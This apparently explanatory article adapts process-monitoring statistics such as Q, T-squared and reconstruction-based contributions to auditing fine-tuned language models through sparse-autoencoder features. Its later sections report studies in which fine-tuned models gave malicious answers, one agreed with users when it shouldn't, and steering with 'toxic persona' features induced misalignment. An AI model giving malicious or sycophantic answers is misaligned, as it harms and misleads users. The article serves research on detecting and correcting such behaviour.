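Q is a sum of squared residuals, one for each sensor, so a sensor's contribution is its own squared residual. T-squared is a sum over components, so the engineer first has to convert it back to sensors. In the version that Alcala and Qin analyse, this means dividing each score by its normal standard deviation, turning the results into sensor values and squaring those:

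$$c_i^{Q} = (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2, \qquad c_i^{T^2} = \Big(\big[P\Lambda^{-1/2}P^\top x\big]_i\Big)^2$$

Each set of contributions adds up to its statistic.

Suppose one of the two thermometers on the same pipe reads too high by $f$ while the other stays at its average. The residual is $(f/2, -f/2)$, so each thermometer contributes $f^2/4$ to Q. Their contributions to T-squared are also equal, so the plot shows that the thermometers disagree but not which one is wrong.

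When a fault in one variable spreads into the contributions of others, engineers call it smearing. It happens because PCA compresses all the readings into a few components and then expands them again, which mixes readings from different sensors.

Smearing can even give a healthy sensor the tallest bar. Alcala and Qin show this in symbols for three sensors and one discarded component. For a numerical version, let the entries of that component, called its loadings, be 0.8, 0.5 and 0.33. If the third sensor reads too high by 1 and the others are at their averages, the score on the discarded component is 0.33, and the residual is 0.33 times the loadings:

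| Sensor | Loading | Residual | Contribution to Q | Share of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.264 | 0.070 | 64% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.165 | 0.027 | 25% |
| 3 (faulty) | 0.33 | 0.109 | 0.012 | 11% |

The contribution plot attributes most of the alarm to the first sensor, although the fault is in the third. A larger fault would be no easier to diagnose, because all three contributions would grow by the same factor.

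### Reconstruction-based contributions

Alcala and Qin propose measuring how far the statistic would fall if the engineer corrected one sensor. For each sensor in turn, the engineer subtracts whatever amount makes the statistic smallest. The size of the fall is that sensor's reconstruction-based contribution (RBC). If the statistic is $x^\top M x$ and $\xi_i$ is the direction of sensor $i$,

$$\text{RBC}_i = \frac{(\xi_i^\top M x)^2}{\xi_i^\top M\, \xi_i}$$

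With a single large fault, the faulty sensor always has the highest RBC, or at least ties for it. If the fault is large enough, ordinary variation is negligible and the reading is approximately $f\xi_j$. Subtracting $f$ from sensor $j$ leaves a reading of zero, which brings the statistic down to zero. The statistic can't be negative, so correcting another sensor can't reduce it further. Alcala and Qin prove the same result from the entries of $M$. Since $M$ never gives a negative statistic, $m_{ii}m_{jj} \ge m_{ij}^2$, and therefore

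$$\text{RBC}_j = m_{jj}f^2 \;\ge\; \frac{m_{ij}^2}{m_{ii}}f^2 = \text{RBC}_i$$

In the three-sensor example, all the sensors tie with an RBC of 0.109. This is better than blaming the wrong sensor, but it doesn't identify the right one. With only one discarded component, a fault in any sensor produces a residual along the same line, so Q can't be used to tell which sensor is faulty. Fuentes-García, Maciá-Fernández and Camacho (2017), in *Evaluation of Diagnosis Methods in PCA-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control*, prove the corresponding result for T-squared with one retained component.

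RBC works better when the residual has more dimensions. Suppose the engineer retains the component with loadings 0.8, 0.5 and 0.33 and discards the other two. If the first sensor now reads too high by 1, the ordinary contributions to Q point to the second sensor, but RBC points to the first:

| Sensor | Contribution to Q | RBC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (faulty) | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

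Alcala and Qin tested smaller faults in the simulation in which Q detected 78.4% of faults and T-squared 25.7%. Three hidden variables drove six sensors, and each of 2,000 faults affected one randomly chosen sensor by a random amount between 0 and 5. A diagnosis was correct if the faulty sensor had the highest contribution, which would happen by chance about 17% of the time:

| Contributions to | Faults detected by Q, ordinary | Faults detected by Q, RBC | Faults detected by T-squared, ordinary | Faults detected by T-squared, RBC |
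|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 78.3% | 90.9% | 60.7% | 91.1% |
| T-squared | 46.8% | 57.6% | 93.8% | 95.8% |
| Combined index | 95.3% | 97.9% | 100% | 100% |

RBC was at least as accurate in every comparison. The choice of statistic mattered even more, and Yue and Qin's combined index gave the best diagnoses. In the thermometer example, RBC for Q alone gives both thermometers the same value. For the combined index, it gives $0.79f^2$ to the faulty one and $0.64f^2$ to the other, because the index also includes the part of the reading that Q leaves out. An engineer can therefore use the two separate charts to see what kind of change occurred, then the combined index to find the faulty sensor.

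### When more than one sensor fails

Fine-tuning usually changes many features at once, so the guarantee for single faults has limited value to an auditor. Alcala and Qin, in *Analysis and generalization of fault diagnosis methods for process monitoring*, grouped five diagnosis methods into three families. Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues (2013), in *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control*, then showed that all three have smearing:

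- complete decomposition, which includes the ordinary contributions above
- partial decomposition, which multiplies each sensor's reading by its entry in $Mx$ and can give negative contributions
- reconstruction-based contributions

They also found that smearing depends on the number of components and tends to be worse between sensors that are normally correlated.

Their simulation again used six sensors and three hidden variables, but some faults affected two sensors equally. For these faults, ordinary contributions to Q gave the correct diagnosis at most 7% of the time. If a correct diagnosis means ranking the two faulty sensors above the other four, random guessing would succeed 1 time in 15 (6.7%). RBC was the best method for single faults but did worse than partial decomposition for pairs. Neither did as well as picking the sensors furthest from their averages, measured in standard deviations.

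Fuentes-García and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a broader comparison. They used data with 10 to 1,000 variables, altering one to three at a time, as well as data from a simulated yeast process and a computer network. In most cases, examining each variable separately worked at least as well as the three multivariate methods. They recommend detecting faults with T-squared and Q but diagnosing them one variable at a time.

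These tests favour looking at variables separately, because the researchers altered only the faulty variables. With the thermometer reading (1, −1), neither sensor looks faulty on its own, but a contribution plot would at least show that the problem involves these two sensors and not others in the plant.

### Contributions from SAE features

Van den Kerkhof and colleagues make an exception when the components have a clear physical meaning. The engineer should then look directly at the scores, without converting them back to sensors. They note that such meanings are seldom available for factory data, but SAE features are meant to have them. In the diagonal version of T-squared, each feature's contribution is

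$$\frac{(f_i - \mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

This formula doesn't mix features, which is what causes smearing in PCA. But a change in one concept can still affect several features, because a dictionary often has more than one feature for similar concepts.

Suppose fine-tuning raises the strength of a concept by four standard deviations. If the concept has one feature, that feature contributes 16 to T-squared. If it has four near-identical features that always fire together, each contributes 16 to the diagonal version of T-squared, which therefore counts the change four times. The full version accounts for their correlation, so the total stays at about 16 and each feature contributes only about 4. An unrelated feature that rose by three standard deviations would contribute 9 and rank above all four, even though it changed less.

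An auditor can avoid both problems by computing one joint contribution for each group of similar features. Alcala and Qin note that $\xi$ can contain several directions, in which case RBC measures how far the statistic falls when the engineer corrects all of them together. Adding a feature to a group never lowers the group's RBC, so the auditor should compare groups of the same size.

Rare features remain a problem because one faint firing can contribute more than all the common features combined. Averaging each feature over many tokens before computing its contribution would reduce this effect.

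### Contributions from directions in the residual

Contributions to Q are harder to interpret because they belong to the coordinates of the activation. Learning that coordinate 1,207 of Gemma's 3,584 contributed the most would tell an auditor almost nothing. The auditor needs the directions along which the residual grew. If $r_{\text{base}}$ and $r_{\text{ft}}$ are the two models' residuals on the same token, these directions come from the matrix

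$$B = \mathbb{E}\big[r_{\text{ft}}\,r_{\text{ft}}^\top\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[r_{\text{base}}\,r_{\text{base}}^\top\big]$$

For any unit vector $v$, $v^\top B v$ is the increase in the average squared residual along $v$. The eigenvector of $B$ with the largest eigenvalue is therefore the direction in which the residual grew most. The eigenvectors are perpendicular and their eigenvalues add up to the average $\Delta Q$, so the eigenvalues can serve as contributions.

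They can also reveal changes that $\Delta Q$ misses. In the earlier example where the residual turns from (1, 0) to (0, 1), $\Delta Q$ is zero, but the eigenvalues of $B$ are 1 and −1, which shows that one direction replaced the other.

$B$ has about 6.4 million distinct entries, so random variation will make some directions look important. The auditor should find the directions using half the documents and measure their contributions on the other half. The tokens with the largest residuals along a direction may suggest what it represents. Chopra's count of the features that switch on or off along a direction could connect it to named features.

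RBC can test a direction that the auditor already suspects, such as one associated with refusal. In Alcala and Qin's formula, $\xi$ can be any direction, not just that of a sensor. An SAE's Q doesn't have the form $x^\top M x$, but the definition still works if the auditor subtracts different amounts of the direction $d$, runs the SAE again each time and records the largest fall in Q:

$$\text{RBC}(d) = Q(x) - \min_a Q(x - a\,d)$$

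Running the SAE again can make a large difference. In the two-direction dictionary with one feature allowed, the new direction (0.6, 0.8) leaves a residual of (0.6, 0) and a Q of 0.36. The residual's squared component along the new direction is only 0.13. Subtracting the new direction from the activation leaves zero, so Q falls to zero and the direction's RBC is the full 0.36.

This example also produces a tie. Subtracting 0.6 of the first known concept leaves (0, 0.8), which the SAE rebuilds perfectly. Such ties should be less common in a real model, because removing one known concept frees only one of about 60 places for active features.

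Engineers have extended RBC to nonlinear models. Alcala and Qin adapted it to kernel PCA in *Reconstruction-Based Contribution for Process Monitoring with Kernel Principal Component Analysis*. *Reconstruction based stacked sparse auto encoder for nonlinear industrial process* extends it to deep networks and finds the size of the correction by iteration. Applying RBC to a language model's SAE is still a proposal, with no published test.

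### Persona features

The closest practice in language models is to rank SAE features by how much fine-tuning shifted them, then test the highest-ranked ones by steering. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used this method in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* to find the features behind emergent misalignment in GPT-4o models trained on bad advice or insecure code.

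Their SAE had 2.1 million features, with 64 active at a time. They trained it on the middle layer of GPT-4o before chat training, then applied it to the chat model before and after the harmful fine-tuning. The search had four steps:

1. They averaged each feature's activation over 44 prompts and ranked the features by their increase, averaged over nine misaligned models.
2. They steered the original chat model with each of the top 1,000 features at the same strength.
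3. For the 40 features that caused the most misaligned answers, they searched for the greatest strength that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less.
4. They kept the ten features with the strongest effects.

The strongest feature was named the "toxic persona" feature. It activates on quotes from morally questionable characters and on prompts that ask the model to play a character without ethical limits. Adding its direction made the original model give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. The increase in this feature alone also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one.

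The feature's activation also rose before the test detected misalignment in the models' answers. When 5% of the training examples were bad, the activation had already risen substantially, but the models still scored 0% on the test.

The ranking was a useful filter but a poor guide to which features mattered most. Wang and colleagues repeated it using 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset in place of the 44 prompts:

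| Feature | Rank on 44 test prompts | Rank on fine-tuning examples |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
| Scathing review | 269 | 316 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | Below 1,000 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 401 | 573 |
| First-person narrative | 573 | Below 1,000 |

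All ten were in the top 0.03% of the dictionary on the test prompts, but none was among the nine features that increased most. The researchers didn't steer with features outside the top 1,000, some of which may also be important. Several of the ten represent some form of sarcasm, and their directions are more similar to each other than those of random features are. A contribution plot would probably divide credit for sarcasm among them.

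This ranking uses the raw increase in activation, while T-squared divides the squared increase by the feature's normal variance. Suppose one feature normally has a standard deviation of 2 and rises by 1, and another has a standard deviation of 0.1 and rises by 0.5. The first ranks higher by raw increase, but contributes 0.25 to T-squared, compared with 25 for the second. Nobody seems to have tested which method gives higher ranks to the features that control behaviour.

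T-squared has one advantage, which is that it treats increases and decreases alike because it squares them. OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, applies the same approach to the 1,000 features that fell most. The one that fell furthest, which a ranking by increase alone would have left out, is associated with the model's normal role as an assistant. Restoring it reduced both misaligned and incoherent answers to below 1% in all the misaligned models.

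### Smaller models

Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, partially replicated these results with chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They trained SAEs with 131,072 features on the chat models, then fine-tuned the models on bad medical advice. They ranked features by the cosine similarity between each feature's direction and the average change in activation just before the model began its answer.

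Ten features that seemed related to misalignment were picked from the top 200 in one layer of each model. They included an "evil persona" and psychological manipulation in Llama, and sarcasm and fictional villains in Qwen. Removing these ten features substantially reduced misaligned answers but didn't eliminate them, and the models' answers stayed coherent.

The highest cosine among the ten Llama features was 0.134. In 4,096 dimensions, the best match among 131,072 random directions would be about 0.07, so the result is unlikely to be chance. But a cosine of 0.134 accounts for only 1.8% of the change's squared length, and the ten features together account for only about 11% if their directions are perpendicular. Features with a small share of the change can therefore have a large effect on behaviour.

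The ranking was fairly stable. When Arditi and Chen repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds, 145 of the top 200 features for Llama and 158 for Qwen were the same every time. This shows that similar training runs shift similar features, but not that the shifts are harmful.

In Arditi and Chen's control experiment, fine-tuning on good medical advice also raised misalignment-related features, though less than bad advice did. They call this surprising and suggest, with very low confidence, that chat training suppresses these features and any further training partly uncovers them. An auditor who saw an "evil persona" feature rise would therefore need to know how much it rises in harmless models. CANARY's filter for style and formatting features wouldn't solve this problem, because the feature's description sounds harmful.

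### Testing what a feature does

A causal test checks whether changing a feature changes the model's behaviour. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) show that a ranking of features may reveal little without such a test. For four models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, they compared versions fine-tuned on harmful advice with versions fine-tuned on harmless advice about the same subjects, so that changes caused by the subject would largely cancel out.

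They read descriptions of the 200 features that rose most in each subject, chose 126 candidates across the four models and steered with each. Only 25 caused misaligned answers, and the size of a feature's shift didn't correlate with its effect when steering. Steering with the strongest feature, from Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of the answers misaligned, though it ranked between 87th and 120th depending on the subject.

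They also tried 50 random features from the same top 200 in three of the models. The table shows the average share of misaligned answers at each feature's best strength, with no more than 10% of answers incoherent:

| Model | Random features | Features chosen by description |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.06% | 4.63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.06% | 2.22% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20% | 3.28% |

Being among the features that changed most was therefore almost no evidence that a feature could cause misalignment. Choosing features by reading their descriptions helped, but about 80% of those chosen still failed the test. It could also miss a harmful feature whose description sounds ordinary.

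Steering shows that a feature can cause a behaviour, but not that it did so in the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning Gemma 3 27B produced at most 35% misaligned answers, so the 62% from steering must partly reflect how strongly the researchers steered the model. They also subtracted features from the misaligned models, and the features that caused the most misalignment weren't always the best at removing it. The more relevant test for an audit is to return a feature to its base-model level in the fine-tuned model and see whether the behaviour disappears.

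Steering with every feature in a large dictionary would take too much computing. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, estimate each feature's effect from a gradient instead. For an answer with log-loss $L$, which is lower when the model considers the answer more likely, the attribution of feature $i$ on one token is

$$-\,(g \cdot d_i)\,\big((a - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

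$a$ is the activation, $\bar{a}$ is its average over many prompts, $d_i$ is the feature's direction, and $g$ is the gradient of $L$ with respect to the activation. The first factor measures how much the answer depends on the feature's direction. The second measures how unusual the activation is along that direction, much as a contribution does. If the activation is 3 above average along the direction but the gradient along it is zero, the attribution is zero. If the activation is 0.2 above average and the gradient is −5, the attribution is 1.

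They applied this to a model that gave bad health advice, using 35 pairs of misaligned and acceptable answers to the same prompts. The 100 features with the largest difference in attribution included more that could steer behaviour, and had a larger average effect, than the 100 that had changed most in activation. The same was true for a second model, which sometimes agreed with users when it shouldn't. The formula is a linear approximation, so it can be wrong for large changes. The researchers confirmed its results by steering.

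All these tests require a known behaviour. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their audit was relatively easy because they already had prompts that revealed the misbehaviour and a grader that could recognise it. An auditor investigating an alarm may have neither, but could return one feature or residual direction at a time to its base-model level and measure how much closer the fine-tuned model's predictions move to the base model's. This test needs no definition of bad behaviour and resembles the one Minder and colleagues used for crosscoder features. Repeating it with random directions, moved by the same distance, would show how large an effect to expect by chance.
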